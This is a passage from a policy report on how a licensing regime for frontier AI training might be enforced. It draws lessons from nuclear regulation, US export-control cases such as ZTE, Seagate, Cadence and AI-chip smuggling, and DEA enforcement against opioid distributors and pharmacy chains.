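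Secrecy also damaged the cases. Lerch's first trial collapsed in 2006 because the defense had not received all the evidence. The Tinners had worked with the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and the Swiss government destroyed many of the files in their case, saying that the weapons designs in them were too dangerous to keep. The Tinners later reached a plea deal. An AI trial could face the same conflict between secrecy and the defense's access to evidence if the evidence included stolen model weights or came from an intelligence source.

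Shutting down the network mattered more than the prison sentences. The intercepted cargo never reached Libya, which gave up its nuclear weapons program in December 2003. But Iran and North Korea kept the knowledge they had already gained, which no prison sentence could have removed.

### What carries over to AI training

Resident inspectors are one of the easiest parts of the nuclear system to copy. An AI agency would have far fewer frontier clusters to watch than the NRC has reactors, so it could place several inspectors at each. They should stay at the cluster between training runs, because a run lasts months while a data center operates for years. Davis-Besse is a reason to rotate in outside specialists as well, since regular inspectors can come to accept a warning sign as normal.

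The NRC stages mock attacks on nuclear plants to check whether guards can repel them. An AI agency could similarly hire hackers to try to steal model weights from a licensee under controlled conditions. This test would provide better evidence of security than a written plan, although a licensee that passed could still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service.

The threat of a shutdown should also work against AI developers that hold licenses. Leaving the hypothetical firm's chips idle would cost it about $5.8 million a day, more than 15 times the NRC's maximum daily penalty. The AI licensing agency could set the conditions for restarting and wait for the company to meet them, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

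The ban on weapons is a much less useful model for dealing with outsiders, because it depends on nuclear material being scarce. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, assumes that a first bomb could take about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Producing either takes specialized facilities, and governments guard and account for existing stocks. Both emit radiation that can help inspectors find them, though shielding can hide enriched uranium quite well. No private group is known to have built an atomic weapon, but the difficulty of getting the material may explain this much more than the minimum prison term does.

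AI chips are ordinary commercial products that sell in the millions each year. A 170-megawatt cluster is hard to hide from a power company, but it looks much like any lawful data center. Inspectors may also lose evidence more easily, because a developer can delete its training logs in minutes, whereas the hole at Davis-Besse was still there when workers finally looked.

Stealing plutonium leaves a shortage in the inventory, but a thief can copy model weights and leave the originals in place. Closing a data center therefore does less to contain an AI model than closing a plant does to contain nuclear material. From the first day of training, an AI agency would have to control where the weights go.

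Nuclear regulators can also estimate risk with much more confidence than an AI agency could. They know roughly how a failed pump or valve changes the chance of core damage, and can grade a breach accordingly. Nobody can yet calculate how much a missed safety test raises the chance of an AI catastrophe. An AI agency would therefore do better to grade breaches by what it can establish, such as whether the developer exceeded its permitted computation, hid records or ignored a compulsory stop.

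The number of sites to watch may also grow. Physics determines how much plutonium a given bomb design needs, but training keeps getting more efficient, so the ability to train a dangerous model might not remain limited to a few data centers.

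## What does the enforcement record of export controls show?

One agency handles both civil penalties and criminal investigations under American export controls, which cover the chips that frontier training depends on. The agency can prove a civil violation without showing intent and has won large settlements, though usually years after the goods left the country. Its harshest penalty, cutting a company off from American goods, stopped most of the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE's operations within a month. The US government then lifted the ban in return for payment and monitoring.

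### Two tracks in one statute

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of commercial goods, software and technology that also have military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act's *Penalties* section (50 U.S.C. 4819) makes it unlawful to violate the Act or any regulation, order or license issued under it, or to attempt or cause a violation. This single prohibition covers shipping without a license, misleading an official and failing to keep records.

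Someone who willfully violates US export controls, which normally means knowing that the conduct is unlawful, faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The civil provision does not mention a mental state, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also penalize a company that shipped goods by mistake. The BIS *Penalties* page lists the civil maximum as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also revoke the offender's licenses or bar it from exporting.

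A training run has no sale price, but Congress could base a similar maximum penalty on the cost of computing. At $2 per chip-hour, the invented firm's 120-day run costs about $690 million, so a maximum of twice the cost would be about $1.4 billion. That is more than ten times the total from the FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day, but less than the $2 billion the firm expects to earn.

The Act treats every statement to BIS as continuing in effect. Anyone who learns that an important fact or intention has changed must tell the agency in writing at once. Under the same rule, an AI developer that got a license for 5×10^26 operations and then decided to double the run would violate it by not reporting the change.

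BIS agents can subpoena records and witnesses, inspect and seize goods, make arrests and set up front companies for undercover work. The same agents can therefore start a case before they know whether the evidence will support a prosecution or only a civil penalty.

The civil track may have a constitutional weakness. BIS imposes penalties after a hearing before the agency, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission did before it lost *Jarkesy*. The government could reply that control of foreign trade has long belonged to the political branches, but that argument would be less convincing for a training run inside the United States. Courts have had little chance to decide the question because companies nearly always settle.

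### Denial orders

A denial order bars its target from taking part in any transaction involving items covered by US export rules. It also bars other companies from supplying the target with those items, so the order can work even if the target refuses to cooperate.

BIS can issue a temporary denial order to prevent an imminent violation without first proving a past one. Its initial orders in 2025 lasted 180 days, and it renewed older ones against Aeroflot and other Russian airlines for a year at a time. After a conviction for any of several offenses, BIS can deny the offender export privileges for up to ten years and extend the ban to the offender's affiliates. It also writes denial orders into settlements and suspends them, so that they take effect only if the company breaks its promises.

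An AI agency could use a similar order against a firm that has no license to suspend, forbidding anyone to sell it chips or rent it computing power. The order would have less effect on a firm that already owned a working cluster, because training uses up electricity but not chips. For such a firm, the order would also have to bind the data center and the power company.

### Cases, staff and money

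The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The budget and staffing figures come from *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters 2026) and *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), in which two of the agency's leaders asked Congress for more money and staff.

| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Indictments | 162 in calendar 2025, up from 112 in 2024 |
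| Criminal convictions | 65 people and companies, with 2,668 months in prison |
| Civil cases completed | 53, with penalties of $108 million |
| Denial orders after convictions | 29 |
| Warning letters | 455 |
| Shipments detained or seized | 705 detentions and 232 seizures |
| Enforcement budget | $87 million in fiscal 2025, $122 million in fiscal 2026 |
| Enforcement positions | 299 in fiscal 2026 |

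Kessler told Congress that total penalties had risen more than 18-fold in a year, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The increase shows less about enforcement in general than it seems to, because one company, Cadence, accounted for 88 percent of the civil penalties in the table. All other cases combined came to less than $13 million, which is still more than 60 times the penalties the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in 2025.

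The convictions are also a mixed group. The longest prison term detailed in the annual report was 16 years, for a woman convicted of cocaine trafficking, money laundering and fraud in a case about exported aircraft. Her sentence makes up 7 percent of the prison time in the table.

BIS checks on some foreign buyers by sending an officer to see whether the goods are where they should be. It completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries, but only 54 took place before shipment. Very few export control officers do this work. A proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) counts 11 abroad in 2025, some covering several countries. Kessler counts 25 enforcement officials overseas, a broader category, and wants 65.

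He also says his investigators have more cases and leads than they can handle. Officials who want a bigger budget have a reason to say this, but the audit agency GAO also found planning problems. BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 and its positions rose from 403 to 585, yet it had no long-term plan for the staff it needed.

### Seagate's $300 million settlement

In August 2020 the US government extended its export controls on the Chinese technology company Huawei to some goods made outside the United States. Two of the world's three makers of hard disk drives announced that they would stop selling to Huawei, while the third, Seagate, announced that it would continue. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023), Seagate then sold Huawei about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion in just over a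 year. It also extended more than $1 billion in credit so that Huawei could buy more.

Seagate settled with BIS in April 2023 for $300 million, the largest penalty BIS had ever imposed without a parallel criminal case. Seagate admitted the conduct, paid no criminal fine, and agreed to several years of audits and a five-year suspended denial order.

A prosecutor would have had a harder case to prove than BIS did. The drives needed a license only if the foreign factory, or a major part of it, was itself a direct product of certain American technology or software. Seagate could have said that it honestly read this rule differently, and its public announcement would have supported that claim. BIS didn't have to disprove that claim in a civil case.

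BIS says the penalty was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's net profit from the sales. In the standard model of deterrence, a penalty of just over twice the profit deters a company that expects about an even chance of being punished. Seagate had announced what it was doing, so it should have expected BIS to notice. But the penalty was only 14 percent of the $2.2 billion maximum, and it came 19 months after the last shipment. Meanwhile, two competitors that followed the rules had given up a large customer. AI developers that obeyed a training limit would face the same problem if a rival ignored it and the agency took years to respond.

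### Cadence and the proof of willfulness

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells chip-design software and hardware. Its customers included China's National University of Defense Technology, whose supercomputers are believed to have simulated nuclear explosions. In February 2015 BIS put the university on the Entity List, which names organizations that can receive certain American goods only under a license. The Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes what Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary did after the listing.

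Cadence's export control officer warned staff by email the same day that sales to the university would now need licenses. Staff kept selling to it under an alias, "Central South CAD Center". In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the university's real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive". Cadence made at least 59 exports to the university, worth about $45 million, before ending the relationship in 2020. It then let the university transfer its contracts to a closely connected company, which Cadence supplied until early 2021.

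The warning email and the alias are strong evidence of willfulness. They also show how knowledge can be divided within a company, because employees in China hid the customer's identity from the compliance staff. The Justice Department charged only the company. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, subject to a judge's approval, and to pay criminal penalties of nearly $118 million. It settled the civil case with BIS for another $95 million.

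Each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other. The net total was $140.6 million, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), or about three times the value of the exports. An AI agency and prosecutors would need a similar arrangement, because companies would be less willing to settle with the agency if prosecutors could then demand the whole amount again.

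The settlement came more than four years after the last transfer and ten years after the first. The usual time limit for export cases is five years, and Cadence helped prosecutors by agreeing to pause it. Peters has since told Congress that he supports a longer limit, according to Torres Trade Law. A longer limit would let investigators finish more cases, but it would not stop an export or a training run any sooner.

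### Credit for voluntary self-disclosure

The Act lets BIS consider a company's cooperation in disclosing a violation when setting a penalty. Under BIS guidelines, the starting figure for a less serious breach is at most half the value of the transaction if the company disclosed it, and at most the full value if it didn't. For an egregious breach, the limit is half the statutory maximum with disclosure and the full maximum without it. BIS then adjusts the figure to the facts, and can count it against the company if it deliberately chose to hide a significant violation.

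Under the Justice Department's own policy, a company that discloses a violation, cooperates and fixes the problem can usually avoid a conviction. Cadence disclosed nothing, and it got only 20 percent off the maximum criminal fine for its partial cooperation because it did not volunteer relevant messages or offer interviews with some of its staff in China.

Disclosing a violation in return for a 50 percent discount on the penalty makes financial sense only if a company thinks it has at least a 50 percent chance of getting caught. Companies also disclose for other reasons, such as to avoid prosecution or because a new owner has discovered the violation.

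The private equity firm White Deer bought Unicat Catalyst Technologies, found that Unicat had sold goods to Iran and other sanctioned countries, and reported this to the government. Prosecutors declined to charge White Deer and made a non-prosecution agreement with Unicat. Unicat's former chief executive pleaded guilty. BIS's share of the civil penalties was $391,183, the value of the Iranian transactions. A similar policy of not charging buyers that report violations might lead an AI company to report an illegal training run by a start-up it had bought. It would have less effect on the start-up's founders, because they would be confessing to their own crime.

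The table compares civil penalties with the value of the goods in six cases. For Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, the value is calculated as half the penalty, because BIS describes the penalty as the statutory maximum, which is twice the value of the transactions.

| Company and destination | Value of goods | Civil penalty | Penalty divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|
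| Haas Automation (Russia and China) | $29,254 | $1.5 million | 51 |
| LuminUltra (Iran) | $33,661 | $685,051 | 20 |
| Cadence (China) | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 2.1 |
| Applied Materials (China) | about $126 million | $252 million | 2 |
| Andritz (Russia) | $3.2 million | $1.6 million | 0.5 |
| Seagate (China) | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.27 |

Small shipments can bring a penalty many times their value because the maximum applies to each violation, however little the goods are worth. Haas's case involved 42 violations. The largest sale in the table led to the smallest penalty relative to its value, and a billion-dollar training run might likewise bring a penalty that is small relative to its cost. The table doesn't prove that BIS favors big exporters, because the cases also differ in how much the companies knew and disclosed.

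Peters considers the current maximum penalty too low to deter. He compares it with the rules on arms exports, which allow up to about $1.2 million per violation. Raising it to that level would matter most for small shipments, because the current maximum for a large shipment, twice its value, is already far above $1.2 million. It would not have increased the penalty BIS could have demanded from Seagate.

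### ZTE and the order that stopped a company

ZTE built phones and network equipment with American parts. In March 2017 it admitted supplying Iran in breach of the US embargo and misleading investigators. It also settled claims over hundreds of shipments to North Korea. It paid $892 million, and BIS suspended a seven-year denial order on condition that ZTE kept to the agreement. A court also appointed a monitor, according to Compliance Week's *The ZTE Department of Commerce Monitor*.

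ZTE had told BIS in two letters that it had disciplined, or would discipline, the employees responsible. On February 2, 2018, BIS asked for a status report, according to Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018). ZTE then admitted that the letters were false. It had paid many of those employees bonuses. BIS activated the denial order on April 15.

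Chipmakers such as Qualcomm and Intel could no longer supply ZTE, and its stock of parts ran out. On May 9, just over three weeks after the order, ZTE told investors that its "major operating activities" had ceased. The earlier $892 million penalty had a much smaller effect.

On May 13 President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business because the ban had cost too many jobs in China. *Too Many Jobs in China Lost* (Meyer, 2018) reports that Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce official who had started the case, said he was "speechless" and was confident that no president had intervened in a law enforcement matter this way before. The White House press secretary said that Trump expected the Commerce Secretary to use his independent judgment.

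ZTE agreed to a new settlement in June. It paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, and replaced its board and senior leadership. The Commerce Department (2018) lifted the order in July, about three months after activating it. The US Senate voted to restore the ban, but Congress left that provision out of the final law.

The deal was only a partial retreat. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Department of Commerce Announces Selection of ZTE Special Compliance Coordinator* (2018) describes a coordinator who answers to BIS and has broad access to the company for ten years. BIS also kept a new denial order in reserve for the same period. An AI agency might reasonably accept new management, inspectors and a large payment from a developer that had lied about its training. But ZTE could wait for a better offer only because it expected its government to negotiate on its behalf, and other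 large companies may have learned to do the same.

#### Fast for an agency, slow for a training run

BIS imposed the order 72 days after its question. It could act that quickly because it had written the order a year earlier and ZTE admitted the false statements. BIS did not have to prove the original sales to Iran again. An AI license could work similarly, with a suspension order agreed in advance and a short list of facts that would activate it.

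Even 72 days would be too slow for a 120-day run, so the advance order would have to take effect within days of a missed report. The firm could argue its case while the chips were idle.

### Smuggled AI chips

The United States restricts exports to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models. By the end of 2024, a joint strike force of the Commerce and Justice Departments had brought 26 criminal cases over sensitive technology, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Enforcement Releases 2024 Year in Review*. The cases covered exports to Russia and Iran as well as China. Large cases about AI chips followed in 2025 and 2026.

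In August 2025, federal agents in California arrested two Chinese nationals, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang. Prosecutors accused them of using their company, ALX Solutions, to send tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China, often through Singapore and Malaysia. An American export control officer in Singapore had checked on a supposed customer and could not confirm that the chips had arrived. Agents later searched the company's office and found messages on the defendants' phones about routing chips through Malaysia to avoid US law. By then the company had been operating for almost three years.

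Peters points to two further groups of indictments, in Florida and Texas. The Florida defendants allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a company that had never handled a real estate deal. Prosecutors say 400 Nvidia A100 chips reached China before law enforcement stopped two further shipments. In the larger Texas case, Alan Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million in Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They had falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. In a related case, prosecutors accused another man of having Nvidia's labels replaced with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN".

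False labels and a sham real estate company make willfulness much easier to prove than it would have been against Seagate. An outsider that ran an illegal training cluster would probably leave similar evidence, because it would have to lie to chip sellers and data centers. Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling, which carries up to 10 years, half the maximum for a willful violation of the export statute.

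The largest case had led to an indictment but no conviction when Kessler reported on it in July 2026. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. One of them, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded the server maker, Super Micro, and sat on its board. Each of the three faces up to 20 years in prison.

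#### How many chips get through?

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to rely on indirect evidence such as advertisements, press reports and trade data.

The criminal cases involved roughly 57,000 chips. The Texas case accounts for around 5,000, assuming about $30,000 a chip, and the Super Micro case for around 50,000, assuming $400,000 for a server with eight chips. The smaller cases add perhaps another 2,000. If smuggling continued at the median rate for two years, 280,000 chips reached China, and investigators have identified about 20 percent of them, or between 2 and 3 percent without the Super Micro case.

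Either figure could be badly wrong. The dates in the cases don't match the two years exactly, some of the chips never left the United States, and prosecutors may be investigating other schemes in secret. The result also depends heavily on one indictment, so it is weak evidence of the chance of catching a typical smuggler.

With a 20 percent chance of detection, the maximum civil penalty of twice the value of the goods would cost a smuggler 40 percent of that value on average. With a 2 percent chance, it would cost only 4 percent, which many smugglers could treat as a business expense. The threat of prison is a further deterrent, but a low chance of detection weakens it too.

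The authorities should find an illegal training run easier to detect than chip smuggling, because a smuggled server can cross a border in a day, whereas the hypothetical cluster of 120,000 chips would stay in one place for months. However, the median estimate of chips smuggled in one year is higher than 120,000. If one organization in China acquired most of those chips, it could build a cluster of that size beyond the reach of American inspectors. An American limit on training would therefore depend partly on how well export controls work.

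### Who gets cut off?

BIS issued 29 denial orders after convictions in fiscal 2025, all of them against individuals. Twenty-one of these people had smuggled or tried to smuggle guns, gun parts or ammunition. Only one case clearly involved advanced electronics, a set of micro-displays for Russia. Twenty of the orders followed smuggling convictions. Only one followed a conviction for violating the export control statute itself, and it was against a man who had tried to send five handguns to Ghana.

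Companies usually receive suspended denial orders, as Seagate did. Losing export privileges adds little to a gun smuggler's prison sentence, but a technology company might lose most of its business. BIS therefore imposes its harshest administrative sanction mostly on people it barely affects. Suspension is defensible because a denial order also harms employees, customers and suppliers who did nothing wrong. But a company that expects the order to stay suspended has less reason to fear it.

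Politics affects the rules as well as the penalties. On December 8, 2025, the day the Justice Department announced the Texas case, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. Hsu had pleaded guilty over unlicensed exports of the same chip. Selling it without a license was still a crime, but defense lawyers in later cases can ask a jury how dangerous the chip can be if the president is willing to allow its sale to China. *BIS Export Controls* (2026), a review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, finds that between early 2025 and June 2026 the government came to use export controls more as a foreign policy tool and less as a national security measure. A president with the power to relax a limit on AI training could likewise use it as a bargaining chip in trade talks.

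The government has also stopped a large American company's product quickly. Export controls led Anthropic to shut off two models for 19 days in June 2026. The government did not have to prove any violation to impose the restriction, and could end it without admitting that it had spared an offender. Officials probably find temporary, reversible orders like this one easier to use against a major developer than a penalty meant to last seven years.

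## What does the enforcement record of drug control show?

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can order a registered company to immediately stop selling opioids, but it rarely did so between 2013 and 2017, while overdose deaths rose steeply. Large distributors and pharmacy chains usually paid settlements that were small relative to their revenue. In the illicit market, decades of long prison sentences raised drug prices only slightly, and some drug makers responded to new bans by changing the drug's molecular structure.

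### One statute for companies and dealers

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 makes it a crime to manufacture or distribute a listed drug "except as authorized". A company gets authorization by registering with the DEA, and must then keep records, guard its stock and report certain orders. Inspectors therefore oversee a factory that makes fentanyl for hospitals, while police investigate a laboratory that makes the same drug for illegal sale. A law on frontier training would need much the same division between license holders and outsiders.

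An unregistered fentanyl dealer faces up to 20 years in prison, or a minimum of 10 years if the mixture weighs 400 grams or more. A registered company that fails to report a suspicious order usually faces only a civil penalty, though knowingly failing to report is a crime punishable by up to one year in prison.

Registration does not protect a company from prosecution if it deliberately supplies the black market. In 2019 prosecutors brought trafficking charges against Rochester Drug Cooperative, a distributor in New York State, and its former chief executive, Laurence Doud. The company paid $20 million, and a judge later sentenced Doud to 27 months in prison. Prosecutors also accused the registered doctors in *Ruan* of distributing drugs unlawfully.

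### The DEA's tools against a registered company

A distributor must run a system that detects suspicious orders from pharmacies, and must report them to the DEA. Under the regulation, these include orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that depart substantially from the customer's normal pattern.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) describes how the DEA can respond to a breach. For minor faults, the DEA sends a letter of admonition. For worse ones, such as failing to report suspicious orders, it can negotiate a written agreement with the company. To revoke a registration, it issues an order to show cause explaining the grounds. The company has 30 days to ask for a hearing, an administrative judge recommends a result, and the head of the DEA decides. The company can keep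 selling during this process.

The DEA can stop sales before any hearing by issuing an immediate suspension order, but it must show an imminent danger to public health or safety. To obtain civil penalties, the Justice Department has to sue or settle.

Revoking a DEA registration is slow. From fiscal year 2010 to 2017, the head of the DEA took an average of 302 days to decide a case after the judge's recommendation. The average fell to 103 days in 2017, but that figure covers only four decisions and excludes pending cases. In one case described in Foley & Lardner's *Revoking Controlled Substances Registrations* (2019), a judge upheld five of seven allegations against a pharmacy in October 2015, and the DEA revoked its registration 850 days later, in February 2018.

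The DEA also sets a yearly quota for the total amount of each drug that manufacturers may produce. It let the quota for oxycodone, the opioid in OxyContin, rise from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013, and didn't make a large cut until 2017. An AI agency with the power to cap total training computation might be just as reluctant to use that power while demand was growing.

### Why suspension orders became rare

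The inspector general counted both kinds of order over ten fiscal years.

| Fiscal year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

A former DEA official attributed much of the drop in suspension orders to the end of two operations in Florida, which had produced orders against 63 registrations. Florida accounted for 65 of the 142 orders issued during the 2010 to 2012 peak. But orders also fell by about two-thirds in the rest of the country, from about 26 a year in that period to about 8 a year from 2013 to 2017.

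A court case probably contributed to the slowdown in suspension orders. In February 2012 a federal judge temporarily blocked the DEA from suspending Cardinal Health, a large distributor, because he could not see from the government's evidence how the company posed an imminent threat. The government presented more evidence at a hearing 26 days later, and he let the suspension go ahead. According to a DEA lawyer, the judge said he would never have blocked it if he had seen all the evidence at the start. A DEA manager told the inspector general that suspension orders slowed after this case.

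The firm in the invented example performs about 1.1×10^26 operations in 26 days, so an AI agency should have its evidence ready before it issues a stop order.

Poor relations between the DEA's investigators and its lawyers also hindered enforcement. A former acting head described these relations as historically "toxic", and staff on both sides said that field offices had become reluctant to send in cases. The agency has since assigned particular lawyers to particular field offices.

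#### The 2016 law

In April 2016 Congress passed the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act, which defined "imminent danger" more strictly. To justify a suspension on that ground, the DEA must now show a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that, without the suspension, someone will die, suffer serious bodily harm or abuse a controlled substance. Hull writes in *DEA Administrative Decisions* that some critics said the law hobbled the agency's suspension power.

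The law didn't cause the original fall, because the DEA's orders had already dropped from 59 in 2011 to 5 in 2015. It may have kept the number low afterward, but the inspector general had too little data to tell. The agency's acting head thought the law mainly required investigators to hand over evidence quickly. He said that if the harm was a year old, the DEA could not meet the new test and would have to use the slower procedure.

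The FRONTIER Act's "imminent catastrophic risk" standard could create the same difficulty with old evidence, such as a bad test result that a developer hid two months ago.

### What the DEA did not know

About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to report suspicious orders, but the DEA's central database held reports from only eight of them. The others reported to local field offices, which never entered the reports in the database. When the inspector general asked for those reports, the DEA could not find them.

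Investigators had to wait for a full year's data before they could analyze the agency's main sales database, because some companies reported every month and others every quarter. A problem that began in 2018 might go unnoticed until 2019. The database also left out nine opioid compounds.

Field offices had little time to follow up leads. Headquarters gave them a yearly list of companies to inspect and judged them on whether they finished it. One office ran its own project against pharmacies dispensing unusually large quantities. The project led to 134 surrendered registrations and 24 orders to show cause, but the manager in charge felt that her superiors just wanted the list completed.

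Even a revocation might not last, because the company could apply for a new registration the next day, and the DEA then had to prove that it should not get one. A DEA lawyer recalled that one field office, "worn out" after years of work on the original case, considered settling for an agreement when the company reapplied.

The DEA had to monitor 1.7 million registrants, so an agency with a handful of licensees could avoid most of these gaps. But the rule on reapplying would do more harm in AI, where one more training run could produce a dangerous model. A training statute should set a minimum waiting period after revocation and require the developer to prove that it has changed.

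### Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA

Masters supplied prescription drugs in bulk to pharmacies across the United States. Its computer program held any order that looked unusual so that staff could investigate before deciding whether to ship it. The DEA concluded that Masters had failed in its duty to report suspicious orders, and revoked the company's registration.

The D.C. Circuit (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the revocation. According to Justia's summary of *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. DEA* (2017), the court reasoned that any order the program held was presumed suspicious, and that employees rarely investigated enough to dispel the suspicion. The DEA did not have to prove that the pills reached the black market or that anyone at Masters intended them to.

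An AI license could work the same way. If a developer's software flagged an unplanned jump in computation or a worrying test result, the developer would have to report it unless staff investigated and recorded an innocent explanation. The agency could then prove a breach from the developer's own logs. But developers might set the software to flag fewer events, so the agency would have to approve the settings.

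The court dates the DEA's decision to 2014, but according to the DEA's *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc.; Order* (2017), the revocation did not take effect until August 16, 2017, two months after the court's ruling.

### Companies that settled and kept selling

McKesson, one of the country's largest drug distributors, paid $13.25 million in 2008 over claims that it had no effective system for reporting suspicious orders, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *McKesson agrees to $150M settlement over reporting of painkiller orders*. Prosecutors later alleged that over the next five years its Colorado operation handled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs and reported 16 as suspicious.

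The Justice Department's *McKesson Agrees to Pay Record $150 Million Settlement* announced a second deal in January 2017. McKesson also had to suspend sales of controlled drugs from distribution centers in four states. The new penalty was 11 times the old one, but less than 0.1 percent of McKesson's annual revenue. The suspensions may have hurt the company more than the penalty, although it could keep selling from its other centers. Closing the whole company would have cut off medicines to hospitals and pharmacies that had done nothing wrong.

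#### Purdue's two guilty pleas

In 2007 the parent of Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug by falsely marketing it as less addictive than rival painkillers. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanors under the responsible-officer doctrine and received probation.

Purdue pleaded guilty again in 2020, this time to deceiving regulators and paying kickbacks to doctors. AP's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026) reports that Purdue admitted falsely telling the DEA it had an effective program to keep its drugs off the black market. Prosecutors charged no individuals, and at the sentencing in April 2026 the judge said that "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence".

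Purdue Pharma's criminal and civil penalties came to $8.3 billion, but the federal government agreed to collect $225 million, less than 3 percent. This left Purdue's remaining assets for its creditors, mostly state and local governments (Reuters, *Purdue Pharma to be sentenced, paving way for opioid settlement*, 2026). The Sackler family, which owned Purdue, received about $10.7 billion from it between 2008 and 2018 and says nearly half of that went to taxes. The family will contribute up to $7 billion over 15 years. A training law could make it harder for owners to empty a company this way by requiring developers to deposit money or buy a bond before each training run.

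Purdue is also a rare example of something like the "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders–Casar bill, because the company dissolves and a new one with a public purpose takes over its business. But the dissolution came through a bankruptcy that took more than six years, and the useful assets survived. If an AI developer dissolved, someone would also have to decide who got its model.

#### The pharmacy settlements of 2025 and 2026

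The Justice Department accused three national pharmacy chains of filling opioid prescriptions despite signs that they were invalid. All three settled without admitting liability.

| Company | Paid to the federal government | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Walgreens (April 2025) | $300 million over six years | Maximum penalty of $80,850 for each unlawful prescription, with millions alleged |
| Walmart (August 2026) | $50 million | Net income of $11.7 billion in the previous six months |
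| CVS (October 2026) | $315 million | More than a decade of alleged violations |

CBS News' *Walgreens to pay $300 million to settle claims* puts the maximum penalty at about $81,000 per prescription. For just one million prescriptions, the maximum would be about $81 billion, so Walgreens paid less than 0.4 percent of what the law allowed. The Justice Department based the settlement on Walgreens's ability to pay, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Walgreens will pay up to $350M in settlement with DOJ*.

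Walmart settled the government's opioid lawsuit for $50 million, less than one day's profit. The Business Times' *Walmart settles US government’s opioid lawsuit, which sought billions, for US$50 million* reports that a judge had already dismissed two of the government's four claims, including one that Walmart failed to report suspicious prescriptions. KSAT's *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (2026) reports that CVS complained of "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards". A numerical limit would leave less room for that defense than those standards or the prescribing rule in *Ruan* did.

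The companies also accepted conditions. Under a seven-year agreement with the DEA, Walgreens must employ enough staff and block prescriptions from known illegitimate prescribers, according to KIRO 7's *Walgreens agrees to $300M opioid settlement over improper prescriptions*. CVS must set up a hotline and watch for unusual prescribing patterns, according to ConsumerAffairs' *CVS agrees to pay $315 million over opioid prescriptions*. An AI agency could impose such conditions before a training run rather than negotiate them after years of litigation.

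The federal payments are only part of what opioids have cost these companies. Walmart agreed in 2022 to pay $3.1 billion to state and local governments, and all opioid settlements together exceed $50 billion. Most of that money came from lawsuits over harm that had already happened, so it is better evidence for liability than for licensing.

Executives of smaller companies have fared worse. Law360's *2 Ex-Telehealth Execs Sentenced For $100M Adderall Scheme* reports that in 2026 a federal judge fined two former telehealth executives $1 million each for illegally distributing a stimulant online and sentenced the company's founder to six years in prison.

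### Did prosecution shrink the illicit supply?

If enforcement makes a drug scarcer or riskier to sell, its price should rise. Dealers can hide a rise by diluting the drug, so researchers also check its purity.

The number of American drug prisoners rose about fifteenfold between 1980 and 2000. *An Empirical Analysis of Imprisoning Drug Offenders* (Kuziemko and Levitt, 2004) estimated that tougher punishment left cocaine prices 5 to 15 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. That effect was small relative to the increase in imprisonment, and other forces outweighed it. Werb and colleagues (2013) found in BMJ Open that US prices for heroin, cocaine and cannabis, adjusted for inflation and purity, fell by at least 80 percent between 1990 and 2007.

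In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the research and found little evidence that more arrests, imprisonment or seizures raise drug prices. But they say the ban itself makes drugs far more expensive than they would be if they were legal. A credible ban on frontier training could likewise matter even if longer sentences added little.

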